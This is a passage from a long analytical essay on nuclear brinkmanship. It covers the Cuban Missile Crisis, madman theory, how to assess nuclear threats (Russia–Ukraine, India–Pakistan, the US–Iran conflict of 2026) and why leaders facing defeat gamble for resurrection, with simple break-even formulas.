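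Khrushchev's government had also tightened its control over the warheads. Soviet officers in Cuba had understood that they could use nuclear weapons if the Americans attacked. Defence Minister Rodion Malinovsky now ordered their commander, General Issa Pliyev, to prepare to repel a landing with all his forces except the strategic missiles and the nuclear warheads. Some accounts, such as the Harvard Gazette's (2007), mention the officers' authority to fire but not that Moscow withdrew it. In *The New York Review of Books*, one sceptic pointed out that if Khrushchev had left the decision to local commanders, he must have tolerated a much higher risk of nuclear war than anyone had suspected. Malinovsky's order suggests that he did not tolerate it for long once an invasion seemed likely.

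### The U-2 and the secret trade

Malinovsky's order could prevent a nuclear launch only if officers in Cuba obeyed it. On Saturday 27 October some of them disobeyed Moscow, and a Soviet missile battery shot down a U-2 over eastern Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Relying on testimony from the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov, McNamara wrote that General Stepan Grechko, a subordinate commander in Cuba, had authorised the shot at the Cubans' urging and against Khrushchev's orders. According to Unredacted, the troops fired because they feared that the plane would discover the nuclear cruise missiles near Guantánamo.

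Khrushchev blamed Castro. "Yesterday you shot down one of them," he wrote the next day, and he asked Castro not to give the Pentagon a pretext to wreck the negotiations. Castro admitted that he had moved fifty anti-aircraft batteries into position on 24 October, with orders to fire at low-flying aircraft, because he feared a surprise attack on the missile sites. He told Khrushchev to ask the Soviet command about the downed plane, and agreed to hold his fire while the talks lasted. Castro had pressed for the fatal shot and accepted the risk of shots like it, though he had not ordered it. *OTD Castro sends letter to Khrushchev requesting nuclear first strike on USA* (2022), from the Center for a Free Cuba, quotes the historian Brian Latell, who thinks that Khrushchev believed until his death that Castro was personally responsible.

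The ExComm in Washington could not tell that Moscow had forbidden the attack. Khrushchev expected the Americans to see it as a deliberate escalation, and they had good reason to. Another U-2, flying from Alaska, had strayed into Soviet airspace that day, and American warships in the Caribbean were dropping depth charges to force the submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, to surface. At about four in the afternoon the Joint Chiefs recommended an air strike for Monday 29 October and an invasion a week later. Most of Kennedy's civilian advisers agreed.

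By then Kennedy had two letters from Khrushchev. The first, which arrived late on Friday, was long and emotional. Khrushchev wrote that he had been through two wars, compared the two governments to men pulling on a rope with "the knot of war" in it, and offered to withdraw the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The second, which Moscow had made public, added a demand that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Kennedy thought Khrushchev could no longer retreat from a public demand. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, disagreed. He thought Khrushchev only needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba, and advised the president to answer the first letter.

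Kennedy offered a promise not to invade Cuba, then gave Khrushchev most of what his second letter had asked for as well. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin privately that the Jupiters would leave Turkey after the Soviet missiles had left Cuba, on condition that nobody described it as a trade. Comstock writes in *Castro's Big Nuclear Secret* that the Jupiters were outdated and vulnerable, so giving them up was a small military loss. It was harder politically, because Turkey and several other NATO governments opposed it. Keeping the promise secret made it much easier for Kennedy to back down.

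On Sunday 28 October Khrushchev announced on Moscow radio, without consulting Castro, that he would dismantle the missiles. A week later Mikoyan told the Cubans that Moscow had received reliable reports that an American attack was about to begin, and that the missiles had lost their value as a deterrent once the Americans discovered them. Mikoyan was trying to calm an angry ally, so he had reason to make the retreat sound calculated. But the terms Khrushchev accepted were close to those he had offered on Friday, before the U-2 was shot down, which suggests that he had been looking for a way out for at least two days.

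### What did Castro ask Khrushchev to do?

Castro wrote to Khrushchev on the night of 26 October from a bunker under the Soviet embassy in Havana, while Ambassador Aleksandr Alekseev and a colleague translated. He expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. He thought an air strike on particular targets was more likely, and he asked for nothing special if one came. He considered a full invasion less likely but possible, and the disputed passage of his letter concerns only an invasion.

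Castro wrote that if the Americans invaded in order to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union "must never allow" circumstances in which they could strike it first with nuclear weapons. The invasion "would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever", in legitimate self-defence, however "harsh and terrible" that might be. These quotations are from the English text in *Cuban Missile Crisis* (Castro and Khrushchev, 1962). The Soviet Union could hardly have prevented an American first strike and removed the danger for good without firing its own missiles first, although Castro never wrote the words "launch a nuclear strike".

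Castro proposed that the Soviet Union use nuclear weapons first if the Americans had already invaded Cuba, but he did not propose attacking while they were only preparing to invade. Both acts are called a "first strike", and people who argue about his letter often mean different ones.

The Russian text that reached Moscow differs slightly. In its English translation, *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (Castro, 1962), Castro's condition is that the Americans "initiate an attack on Cuba", which could include an air strike, although two sentences earlier he still wrote about an occupation. The request is weaker, because he says only that the moment would be right for "considering" the elimination of the danger. A nervous reader in Moscow who expected an air strike within hours could have thought Castro's condition was about to be met.

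Khrushchev's reply of 30 October left out the condition. "You proposed that we be the first to carry out a nuclear strike," he wrote. He said this would have started a thermonuclear world war in which Cuba would have burned first and its people would have "perished heroically". He called the proposal wrong and added that communists fought imperialism to win, "not in order to die", though he said he understood Castro's reasons.

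Alekseev delivered Khrushchev's letter the next day and reported Castro's reaction in *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962). Castro protested that he had meant a case in which the Americans had attacked Cuba and Soviet soldiers were dying beside Cubans. He said that either Khrushchev had misunderstood or the translation was wrong. Alekseev answered that the translation was correct and that Moscow had understood the condition. Thirty years later, he told the Havana conference that he and his colleague had not known Spanish perfectly, and that he could not see why Khrushchev had read Castro's letter as a call for a pre-emptive strike. The cable deserves more weight than this later account because Alekseev wrote it the same day, though in 1962 he was defending his own translation.

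Castro's written answer of 31 October was a weaker defence than he thought, because he denied that the Soviet Union would be the aggressor but not that it would fire its nuclear weapons first. The blog post *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (dwkcommentaries) quotes long passages from it. Castro allowed that his words had been open to misinterpretation. But he argued that once the Americans had attacked Cuba, nobody should leave them "the privilege of deciding" when to use nuclear weapons, because whoever fired first would have a great advantage. He said the Soviet reply should be a strike "that would annihilate them".

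The quarrel became public in 1990, when *Time* printed extracts from Khrushchev's memoirs accusing Castro of demanding a pre-emptive strike. Castro's government published the letters in reply, and the Deseret News reported them under the headline *Letter Shows Castro Opposed Pre-emptive Strike Against U.S* (1990). That headline was too favorable to Castro, but Khrushchev's version was unfair to him because it left out that he had proposed a strike only if the US invaded Cuba.

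The 31 October letter is also the best early evidence on whether Castro accepted Cuba's destruction. He wrote that the Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them and still had not asked Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles or give way. He was furious when he wrote it and the danger had passed, so the letter may make him sound more resolute than he had felt five days earlier. In his less stark letter of 26 October, he wrote that Cuba would keep hoping for peace until the last moment and was ready to face whatever came.

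In Havana in 1992, McNamara asked Castro whether he would have recommended using the warheads, and what would have happened to Cuba if the Soviet forces had fired them. Castro replied that he had been certain an invasion would lead to nuclear war and that "we would disappear". He said he would have agreed to use nuclear weapons, and that the war would have ended in disaster for Cuba, the Soviet Union and the rest of the world. According to Comstock, Castro added that McNamara and Kennedy would have done the same in his place, and McNamara answered that he hoped to God they would not have.

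In these answers Castro comes close to accepting his own death and his country's, but two beliefs made this easier. He thought that the Americans would probably attack soon whatever he did, and that an invasion would lead to nuclear war in any case. On those assumptions, striking first would not have been what destroyed Cuba, because an invasion would already have doomed it. He saw himself as cornered, and he would not save himself by giving up the missiles. He also had no power to fire them. A leader who can only urge someone else to start a nuclear war may write more boldly than one who has to give the order, so the letter is better evidence of what Castro believed than of what he would have done if he had controlled the missiles.

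Castro wrote to stiffen Khrushchev's resolve, but his letter probably weakened it. Michelle Paranzino of the US Naval War College thinks that it alarmed Khrushchev and spurred him to settle. It could only have been one of several reasons, because Khrushchev had offered terms before Castro wrote, and Mikoyan recalled that the letter arrived on Sunday, when the leadership was already discussing what to do. Zubok finds that the letter also gave Moscow an excuse to keep Cuba out of the talks.

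### What were the odds of war?

Writers on the crisis often quote Kennedy's view that the odds of war were "somewhere between one out of three and even". His speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, published the figure in a 1965 biography, after Kennedy's death. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) gives it as the odds of "war", and an earlier chapter by Hellman describes it as an estimate Kennedy made later. The Harvard Gazette credits the same odds to historians looking back. The figure is therefore a remark Kennedy made after the crisis, as reported by an admirer, and it does not specify nuclear war. A war over Cuba or Berlin might have stayed conventional.

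If Kennedy did mean nuclear war, and already held that estimate when he announced the blockade, he was extraordinarily reckless. The break-even formula implies that a leader who accepts a one-in-three chance of disaster values winning at least half as much as he dreads the disaster, unless he expects to lose heavily by backing down. Nothing else Kennedy did in those two weeks was consistent with such recklessness. He more likely meant a wider range of wars, or arrived at the figure later, as events got worse.

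Kennedy's advisers sat in the same meetings and saw the same intelligence, but they disagreed about the risk. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk of nuclear war at one in a hundred. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, said that the ExComm had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange. McNamara feared that he "might never live to see another Saturday night". None of them knew about the tactical warheads or the nuclear torpedoes, and knowing about them should have raised every estimate. Hellman also warns that participants may later have had reasons to exaggerate the danger or play it down.

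Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds*, tried to combine the two best-known estimates of the chance of nuclear war. He averaged 41.7 per cent, the middle of Kennedy's range, with Bundy's 1 per cent to get a starting estimate of 21.3 per cent. He then assumed that nuclear war would have required a major military attack first, such as an invasion of Cuba, and that half of such attacks would have led to nuclear war. This implies about a 43 per cent chance that one side would attack. Since neither did, he used Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to lower the risk of nuclear war to 11.5 per cent. He then lowered it to 7.5 per cent to account for the other Cold War crises that passed without nuclear war.

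Lundgren's result depends heavily on how much confidence he placed in his starting estimate. He gave it about as much weight as the evidence from a single crisis, so one peaceful ending nearly halved it. If he had given it the weight of ten crises, it would have fallen only to about 19 per cent. Taking the midpoint of a president's estimate and his adviser's is also hard to justify, because the two men may have been talking about different kinds of war.

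Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, relies on judgement instead of a formula. After studying the incidents in detail, he concluded that humanity would have little chance of surviving ten crises as severe as this one, and he put the risk of full-scale nuclear war at more than 10 per cent. His figure is imprecise, but he and Lundgren used different methods and both estimated a far higher risk than Bundy, who did not know what was on the island when he made his estimate. Even Bundy's 1 per cent was ten times the risk the world should have tolerated in the earlier example.

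### Restraint or luck?

Much of the record supports the view that leaders pull back when they can see the danger plainly. Khrushchev turned his ships round, withheld the warheads and gave up the missiles for a promise he knew he could not enforce. He also gave up 98 tactical warheads that the Americans did not know were in Cuba, partly out of frustration with Castro. Malinovsky ordered them home on 20 November. Kennedy refused the air strike when most of his advisers wanted it, then made a secret concession to settle the crisis. In the documents, neither man says he was afraid for his own life. Khrushchev wrote about ruined cities and millions of deaths. McNamara's fear that he might not live to see another Saturday night is one of the few personal fears on record. Fear of war restrained both leaders, but it is impossible to tell how much of it was self-preservation and how much was concern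 for their countries.

McNamara tended to credit luck for the peaceful outcome, though not consistently. In the remarks that the Carnegie Endowment published in 2001, he said that the two sides had avoided nuclear war "solely" because they were lucky. A year later, in Arms Control Today, he wrote that they had been "lucky, but not only lucky", and gave Kennedy credit for slowing the decision down. The later version fits the evidence better. Kennedy chose to be patient, but his patience could not stop Grechko from firing at an aircraft or a pilot from losing his way over Siberia. If either incident had led to an attack, American troops would have landed among nuclear weapons that no one in Washington believed were there. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had urged Kennedy to bomb the missiles, called the outcome "pure dumb luck", but apparently did not see that a peaceful outcome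 would have required much more luck if Kennedy had followed his advice.

Caution also came late. In the summer Khrushchev had sent the missiles without a plan for an American blockade, and in October Kennedy made a public demand over weapons that, in McNamara's view, did not change the nuclear balance. Each man could still believe then that the other would give way, so the wish to avoid war did little to hold him back. It began to restrain them only when both had committed themselves in public and put armed men in one another's path, and by then they had lost some of the control they needed to stop. A vivid sense of danger did not make Castro cautious either. He expected an attack sooner than Kennedy or Khrushchev did, and he asked for nuclear retaliation if it became an invasion.

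On 28 October, Khrushchev warned Castro that shooting down the U-2 could wreck the settlement. Yet two days later, once he had the settlement, he told Castro that the shootdown had been "a useful act because it ended without complications".

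## Do leaders who threaten annihilation mean it?

Kennedy and Khrushchev both tried to look determined without looking unhinged, but other leaders have thought that looking a little unhinged would help. A nuclear threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would kill the person who makes it, so a leader may gain by seeming willing to do it anyway. Political scientists call this idea madman theory. Daniel Ellsberg lectured on the political uses of madness in 1959. H. R. Haldeman, President Richard Nixon's chief of staff, later recalled that Nixon used the name "madman theory" himself and wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the Vietnam War.

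### Does it pay to seem mad?

A little doubt about a leader's sanity might be enough to make a threat work. In the game of Chicken described earlier, the adversary gets 1 for defying a threat safely, 0 for complying and −9 for disaster, so he should comply once he sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the leader is mad enough to act. This is true even if the leader is sane and most observers think so.

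A leader irrational enough to start a nuclear war over a small demand might also start one after getting what he asked for. If the adversary puts that chance at 20 per cent, complying is worth −1.8 to him instead of 0, and he will comply only if he thinks defiance carries more than a 28 per cent chance of disaster. A leader who wants to profit from seeming mad has to look reckless before he gets his way and dependable afterwards, which is difficult.

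Research gives the theory only limited support. Roseanne McManus, in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), found that a reputation for madness made leaders worse at deterring challenges in general and sometimes hurt them in crises too, though it helped under certain conditions. Joshua Schwartz, in *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023), ran survey experiments in which perceived madness gave a leader a modest advantage over foreign adversaries but reduced the leader's support at home. McManus's evidence probably deserves more weight because it comes from real leaders, while people answering a survey are not under threat. However, leaders with such reputations may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure.

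### Nixon's secret alert

Nixon tried something like this in October 1969. For more than two weeks, American nuclear forces raised their readiness in ways Soviet intelligence could detect, and late in the month armed B-52 bombers flew patrols over Alaska. *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) describes the alert as an attempt to make Soviet leaders press the Vietnamese communists for concessions at the Paris peace talks. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hid the alert from Congress and the public. They attached no demand to it, so it could work only if Soviet leaders noticed it, took fright and worked out what Nixon wanted.

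Neither the Soviet nor the Vietnamese government seems to have changed course. Soviet leaders were preoccupied with China, whose troops had fought theirs on the border in March. After those clashes, they had raised the alert level of their missile forces in the Far East for several days. In September a Soviet writer with KGB connections wrote in a London newspaper that the world would learn of a Soviet strike on China only afterwards. Anyone in Moscow who noticed Nixon's bombers had at least as much reason to connect them with China as with Vietnam.

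The alert was a poor test of madman theory because nobody had given Soviet leaders a demand to meet. But Nixon had accepted some risk of an accident or a Soviet overreaction, apparently without gaining anything.

Threats can also arrive late for more ordinary reasons. During a crisis in 1986–87, a leader of Pakistan's nuclear programme told an Indian journalist that Pakistan would use the bomb if its existence was at stake. Perkovich writes that the journalist then spent several weeks seeking a higher bid for the interview, so the warning reached India long after Pakistan intended.

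### How to tell a serious threat from rhetoric

Perkovich, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that journalists and officials use the word "threat" far too freely. He proposes four terms instead:

- An allusion is a reminder that a state has nuclear weapons and could do terrible damage with them, without any specific or imminent threat to use them. His examples include Trump's boast to the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un in January 2018 that his nuclear button was bigger than Kim's and that it worked.
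- A gesture is an action with nuclear forces that a government wants others to detect. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Emmanuel Macron sent two more nuclear-armed submarines to join the one France always keeps at sea. He didn't announce it, but he meant Russia to notice.
- A preparation is a step towards using the weapons soon, such as taking warheads out of storage and mounting them on missiles.
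- An expressed threat is an official statement, backed by gestures or preparations, that nuclear weapons may follow imminently unless the adversary does something or stops doing it.

Perkovich judges how serious a statement is by whether it comes from the leader who can order a launch, whether it contains a clear demand, whether the state's losses meet its own stated criteria for nuclear use, and whether the leader would have to act at once to remove the danger. He judges actions by whether they are secret, hard to detect and rare, whether they involve nuclear weapons, and whether they fit an attack better than an effort to protect the state's forces. The more of these conditions are met, the greater the danger.

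Secrecy is a bad sign because a government that planned to strike would hide its preparations, while one that only wanted to frighten people would let them show. Nixon's alert was rare, involved nuclear weapons and was kept secret from the public, so some of the questions about actions would have made it look dangerous. But it came with no demand, which would have made it look less dangerous, and Perkovich classes the alert as a gesture.

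He accepts that the answers will seldom be a plain yes or no, and suggests shading them from white to dark red. The method works better for battlefield weapons than for deployed long-range missiles, which Russia and the United States can launch within minutes, without visible preparations. Battlefield warheads usually sit in storage, and moving them takes time, which gives intelligence agencies a chance to detect the movement.

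The number of nuclear threats depends heavily on the definition. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote that the United States made none between 1962 and 1984. The political scientist Richard Betts counted any official suggestion that nuclear weapons might be used if a dispute went badly, and found at least five American cases, including one in 1973 and one in 1980. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Nixon and Kissinger raised the alert level of American forces to keep Soviet troops out of Egypt. Kissinger said in 1985 that they had been "far from a decision to go to nuclear war". Perkovich notes that Kissinger was often duplicitous but believes him on this point.

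### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between 24 February 2022 and 17 December 2024. Perkovich thinks only one of them was more than an allusion or a gesture. For example, Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert three days after the invasion of Ukraine began, but Western governments saw no sign that he was preparing to use them.

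The exception came in late September and early October 2022, when Ukrainian troops were routing the Russian army in the Kharkiv region and pressing it around Kherson. On 21 September Putin said that Russia would use "all weapon systems available to us" if anyone threatened its territory, and added, "This is not a bluff." According to Bob Woodward's book *War*, which Perkovich cites, American intelligence agencies then told President Joe Biden there was up to a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons against Ukraine if Russian lines collapsed and Russia's hold on Crimea came into doubt.

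People often quote the 50 per cent without the condition. If, for illustration, the chance of such a collapse was one in five, the overall risk was at most 10 per cent, which would still have been enormous. The Russian army withdrew from Kherson in November without collapsing, and Crimea stayed in Russian hands, so the estimate was never tested.

How far the preparations went is not publicly known. Intercepted Russian military communications contributed to the American estimate, but the details remain secret. Perkovich has heard only vague hints that the intelligence included activity around battlefield nuclear weapons, and the physical half of his assessment of this episode assumes this activity took place. An article in the security journal per Concordiam states flatly that nobody has detected material preparations for a Russian first strike. Perkovich's view that the threat was urgent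 is plausible, since Putin himself made the threat during a serious defeat, but outsiders have to take the most important evidence on trust.

By the end of October Putin was saying that Russia had only hinted at nuclear weapons, and only in response to Western statements. CISAC's *Holding one's nerve in the face of Russian nuclear threats* argues that Moscow had realised its threats were not working. Ukrainians went on fighting because they thought defeat would end their country. Western governments kept supplying weapons, though more slowly than they might have. The United States, Britain and France reportedly sent Moscow coordinated private warnings. The threats also alarmed China and India, whose goodwill Putin needed. Officials in Washington soon sounded calmer. CNAS's *The Real Russian Nuclear Threat* (2023) quotes the director of national intelligence telling senators in May 2023 that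 Russian nuclear use was "very unlikely".

The threats may still have served Putin's aims. Drezner, in *Vladimir Putin Would Like You to Know He Has Matches*, calls their effect uneven and notes that some hawks believe the threats kept NATO from responding more strongly to the invasion. Putin could delay weapons deliveries by several months, which can matter a great deal at the front, without anyone being sure he meant his threats.

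In 2024 Putin widened Russia's nuclear doctrine to allow a nuclear response when a non-nuclear state attacks with a nuclear state's support. Ukrainian drones and missiles have since struck deep inside Russia almost daily, but he has not used nuclear weapons.

Russian officials and major media outlets argued for battlefield nuclear weapons more openly in 2026 than at any time since the invasion of Ukraine, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China again warns Russia not to use nuclear arms against Ukraine* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that China had told Russia, "even in ultimatum form", not to think of using them. Zelenskyy has an obvious interest in saying so, but a European official also said that senior Chinese officials had told a Western government they had passed on the warning. Western officials saw no sign that Russia was preparing to use the weapons, and thought it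 wanted to frighten Ukraine's allies into cutting their support.

Most of the people who talk loudest about nuclear war also fail Perkovich's first test, because they cannot order a launch. Sergei Karaganov, a political scientist who advises the Kremlin, has repeatedly urged a pre-emptive nuclear strike but has no authority to order one. The former president Dmitry Medvedev also lacked that authority when he invoked the Dead Hand retaliation system against Trump in 2025. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) concludes that Putin does not want a nuclear war but raises the threat of one to bully and coerce.

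But the answer to another of Perkovich's questions may be changing. Ukrainian strikes have worsened Russia's fuel shortages. Jennifer Kavanagh, an American military analyst who had recently visited Moscow, told the newspaper that Russian messaging now presents Putin as "backed into a corner". This messaging may be a way of frightening the West, but it may also be partly true. If so, Putin's past restraint is a weaker guide to what he will do next.

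### India and Pakistan in May 2025

In May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and the two countries fought for four days. After the ceasefire Trump said the United States had stopped what "could have been a bad nuclear war". Analysts from both countries dispute this. According to Perkovich, papers by Moeed Yusuf and Rizwan Zeb on Pakistan and by Rakesh Sood on India conclude that neither government made a nuclear threat or thought the other had made one.

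Trump was claiming credit for the ceasefire, so he had a reason to describe the danger as large. The analysts may also be biased, since Yusuf was once Pakistan's national security adviser, Sood was an Indian ambassador, and both governments like to appear responsible with their weapons. But they agree about what happened despite their opposite national loyalties, which makes their account of the threats more convincing than Trump's.

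Specialists disagree about earlier crises. Perkovich thinks the top leaders of India and Pakistan made no credible nuclear threats in the 1999 Kargil war or in the five violent crises since. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, lists Pakistan among the states that have used nuclear threats, citing the mobilisation of both armies after an attack on India's parliament in 2001. Both can be right if Pakistan made threats that were not credible. When Pakistan tested nuclear-capable missiles during that standoff, India's foreign ministry dismissed the tests as "antics" for Pakistan's domestic audience. Dismissing them made it easier for India not to respond.

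Even if nobody threatened nuclear war in 2025, Trump's worry was not absurd. In Schelling's picture of brinkmanship as a slope, two nuclear-armed states that bomb each other risk nuclear war whether or not either mentions it.

### The United States and Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On the first day an Israeli air strike with American support killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Iranian state survived this decapitation strike (an attack meant to kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces), and Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him within about a week. Iran fired on Israel and the Gulf Arab states and closed most of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes.

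Trump responded with a series of deadlines, the most extreme on 7 April. Hafezi and Hunnicutt reported for Reuters in *Trump Threatens to Kill ‘A Whole Civilization’ Over Strait of Hormuz Closure* (2026) that he gave Iran until 8 p.m. Washington time to end its blockade, or the United States would destroy every bridge and power plant in the country. "A whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again," he wrote, adding that he did not want this but that it would probably happen. Legal experts told NPR that such indiscriminate destruction would be a war crime, according to Michigan Public's *Trump warns 'a whole civilization will die tonight'* (2026).

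Trump was threatening to destroy one nation with conventional bombs, which falls short of threatening civilizational catastrophe. The damage could still have spread far beyond Iran. Iran said it would retaliate against American allies in the Gulf, whose desert cities depend on power and desalinated water. A Revolutionary Guard general warned that Iran would deprive the United States and its allies of the region's oil and gas "for years".

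Less than two hours before the deadline, Trump called off the strikes and agreed to suspend the bombing for two weeks if Iran opened the strait (Mroue, Gambrell and Magdy, 2026, *Trump agrees 2-week ceasefire*, Associated Press). He credited conversations with Pakistan's prime minister and army chief, and called Iran's ten-point peace plan "workable". Iran's Supreme National Security Council accepted the ceasefire but said it did not mean the end of the war. By then the war had killed more than 1,900 people in Iran and more than 1,500 in Lebanon, where Israel was fighting Iran's ally Hezbollah.

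Trump's threat to destroy a civilization achieved, at most, a pause in the fighting. He could say that Iran had agreed to a truce and to open the Strait of Hormuz hours after he made it, while Iran could say that he had backed down and accepted its plan as a basis for talks. Later events favour the Iranian account. The talks in Islamabad failed, and on 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iran. The two governments signed a memorandum in June, but they soon disagreed about what it meant for the strait, and fighting resumed on 8 July. That month the United States was again attacking Iran to end its control of the strait, according to AFP's *Iran says progress in Oman talks on Strait of Hormuz management* (2026).

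Trump had also dropped his earlier deadlines just before they expired, as FOX 10 Phoenix's *Timeline* (2026) shows, so Iranian leaders had some reason to expect him to drop this one. They could not be sure, because he had already gone to war and helped kill their supreme leader. The killing made threats against their own lives believable, but it probably also made concessions look less safe. The same problem weakens a madman's threats, because his targets doubt that giving in will protect them.

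By mid-September Iran was dismissing talks while Trump claimed that it wanted a deal "quickly and badly", according to The National's *Iran dismisses US talks as Strait of Hormuz crisis deepens* (2026). Two days after Trump spoke at the United Nations on 22 September, American and Iranian negotiators in New York were exploring a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade, according to sources cited in *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The two sides did not reach a deal.

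Early in November Trump gave three different impressions in four days. On the 2nd, asked whether he was considering strikes after the midterm elections, he said "No". The next day he said he had no immediate plan for them. On the 5th, after his party had lost the elections, he said he would "rather not destroy the rest of the country" but might have to. *Donald Trump*, a Jerusalem Post article published the next day, also quotes him conceding that the war had hurt Republicans and saying he would make the same decision again. Salem (2026) reported for CNN, in *Iran’s hardliners see a weakened Trump*, that Iranian hardliners read the election result as a reason to ask for more.

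The two sides were still deadlocked at the start of December. On the 1st Trump said he was no longer seeking an agreement, according to National Herald's *Trump says US no longer seeks agreement with Iran amid rising tensions*. At an earlier Thanksgiving ceremony he had claimed that more oil was passing through the strait than before the war. That is hard to reconcile with monitoring figures in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart's *Пробив*, which put shipping in the week to 18 November about 65 per cent below its pre-war level. On the 4th Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's security council, said that Trump "lacks the courage to admit defeat" and that the strait would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions. These include compensation for war damage and an end to the blockade, sanctions and American threats, according to Shafaq News' *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait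 of Hormuz* (2026).

The American and Iranian governments have each been betting that the other will find the damage unbearable first. Trump faces mostly political danger, while Iran's leaders have already seen that they can be killed in their own capital. If self-preservation decided such contests, Iran's leaders should have given way first, but after nine months they had not.

### How a bluff can still lead to war

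A leader who does not intend to carry out a threat can still start a war by making it, because the other side may believe him. Michael Gerson, who studied the Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969, found no evidence that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike on China, but Chinese leaders could not know that. Soviet threats had frightened them so much that when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport that September to calm things down, they suspected the gesture was a smokescreen for a sudden invasion.

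A government that takes a bluff seriously will try to protect its weapons, perhaps by moving missiles out of their bases. This can look to the bluffer like preparation for an attack. He may then raise his own alert in earnest, even though neither side wanted a war at the start.

A threat also changes the calculation of the leader who makes it. In the earlier example, a leader who lost nothing by backing down had a break-even risk of 10 per cent. If he has told the world that he isn't bluffing, he may lose as much by backing down as he would gain by winning. His break-even risk then doubles to 20 per cent. This is why most leaders prefer vague language. Perkovich warns of "commitment traps", in which a leader must either act on a threat or lose credibility.

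Leaders who often make threats and then do nothing create another danger. People stop believing them, and someone may conclude that only a real attack will restore the fear. Karaganov made this argument in May 2026, when he wrote that Western elites were not afraid because they felt certain Russia would never use nuclear weapons against them, and that Russia needed to "instill primal fear in them". Western governments are usually right to ignore Russian threats, but ignoring them makes his case easier to argue in Moscow.

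Finally, some threats require a leader to start something dangerous that he cannot easily stop. Iran has reported several ships hitting naval mines in the Strait of Hormuz and demands that crews follow a route it has chosen, while the American navy escorts tankers through despite this demand. In late November two more tankers struck mines, one of them carrying over 2 million barrels of crude, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The mines would remain in the water even if either government decided to back down. The situation is close to Schelling's roulette wheel, since nobody in Tehran or Washington chooses which ship will be hit or how many of its crew will die.

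## Do rulers take larger risks when defeat would cost them power or life?

Kennedy might have lost votes if he had let the missiles stay in Cuba, but nobody would have put him on trial or shot him for it. Many rulers cannot count on that, and for those facing defeat, stopping may be as dangerous as going on.

A ruler who expects defeat to bring overthrow or death may gamble for resurrection, continuing or widening a losing fight because only an unlikely victory would save him or her. Economists use the same phrase for insolvent banks. When a bank owes more than it owns, its owners keep the bank if a very risky loan pays off but lose nothing further if it fails, because depositors or taxpayers bear the loss. A ruler who has already lost enough to be overthrown is in a similar position, with soldiers and civilians bearing the further losses.

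### Why losing leaders keep fighting

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to leaders who use force abroad and answer to a public that knows less than they do. The public cannot tell whether a war was a sensible risk when it began, so it has to judge the leader by the outcome. Punishing failure discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a losing leader a reason to continue a war that a well-informed public would end, because he will lose office if he stops now. It also sometimes removes a leader who made the best possible decision and was unlucky.

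In the model in Goemans and Fey's *Risky but Rational* (2008), a leader who expects to do badly can gain from gambling even when everyone knows how the war is going. The leader cares only about staying in office, and his chance of doing so rises steeply around the point where he has just enough support and flattens out on either side. With illustrative values in their formula, a leader who expects a result of 0.4, on a scale from 0 for total loss to 1 for total victory, has about an 8 per cent chance of staying in office. A strategy with an even chance of 0.3 or 0.5 has the same average result but raises his chance of staying to about 25 per cent. For a leader who expects 0.6, a similar gamble would cut that chance from about 92 to 75 per cent, so he has an incentive to avoid it.

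Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany in the winter of 1916–17. By their account, its political leaders badly needed a peace good enough to satisfy their supporters at home. Britain would not offer one, although it knew how dangerous German submarines could be. Germany then let its submarines sink merchant ships without warning, knowing this would probably bring the United States into the war. The United States joined in April 1917, and Germany lost the following year.

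Germany's leaders may not have made the decision mainly out of fear for their own positions. The head of the naval staff had predicted that the submarines would force Britain to make peace within about five months, before American troops could make much difference. Leaders who believed him could have made the same decision even if defeat had not endangered them personally.

### Adding the cost of backing down

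The break-even formula can take account of a ruler's fear of defeat. Let C be what he loses by backing down, so that backing down is worth −C to him instead of 0. He then prefers to hold firm while:

(1 − p) × B − p × L > −C

which means while:

p < (B + C) / (B + L)

This still assumes that holding firm brings victory unless disaster comes first. For a ruler who is losing, victory is unlikely even without a disaster. Let w be his chance of winning if no disaster happens, and suppose that otherwise he ends up losing C anyway. As long as C is smaller than L, he holds firm while:

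p < w(B + C) / [w(B + C) + L − C]

The table keeps the earlier values of B = 1 and L = 9. When C reaches 9, the ruler accepts any risk short of certain disaster.

| Cost of backing down (C) | Break-even risk if holding firm always wins without a disaster | Break-even risk if it wins three times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3% |
| 4 | 50% | 23% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

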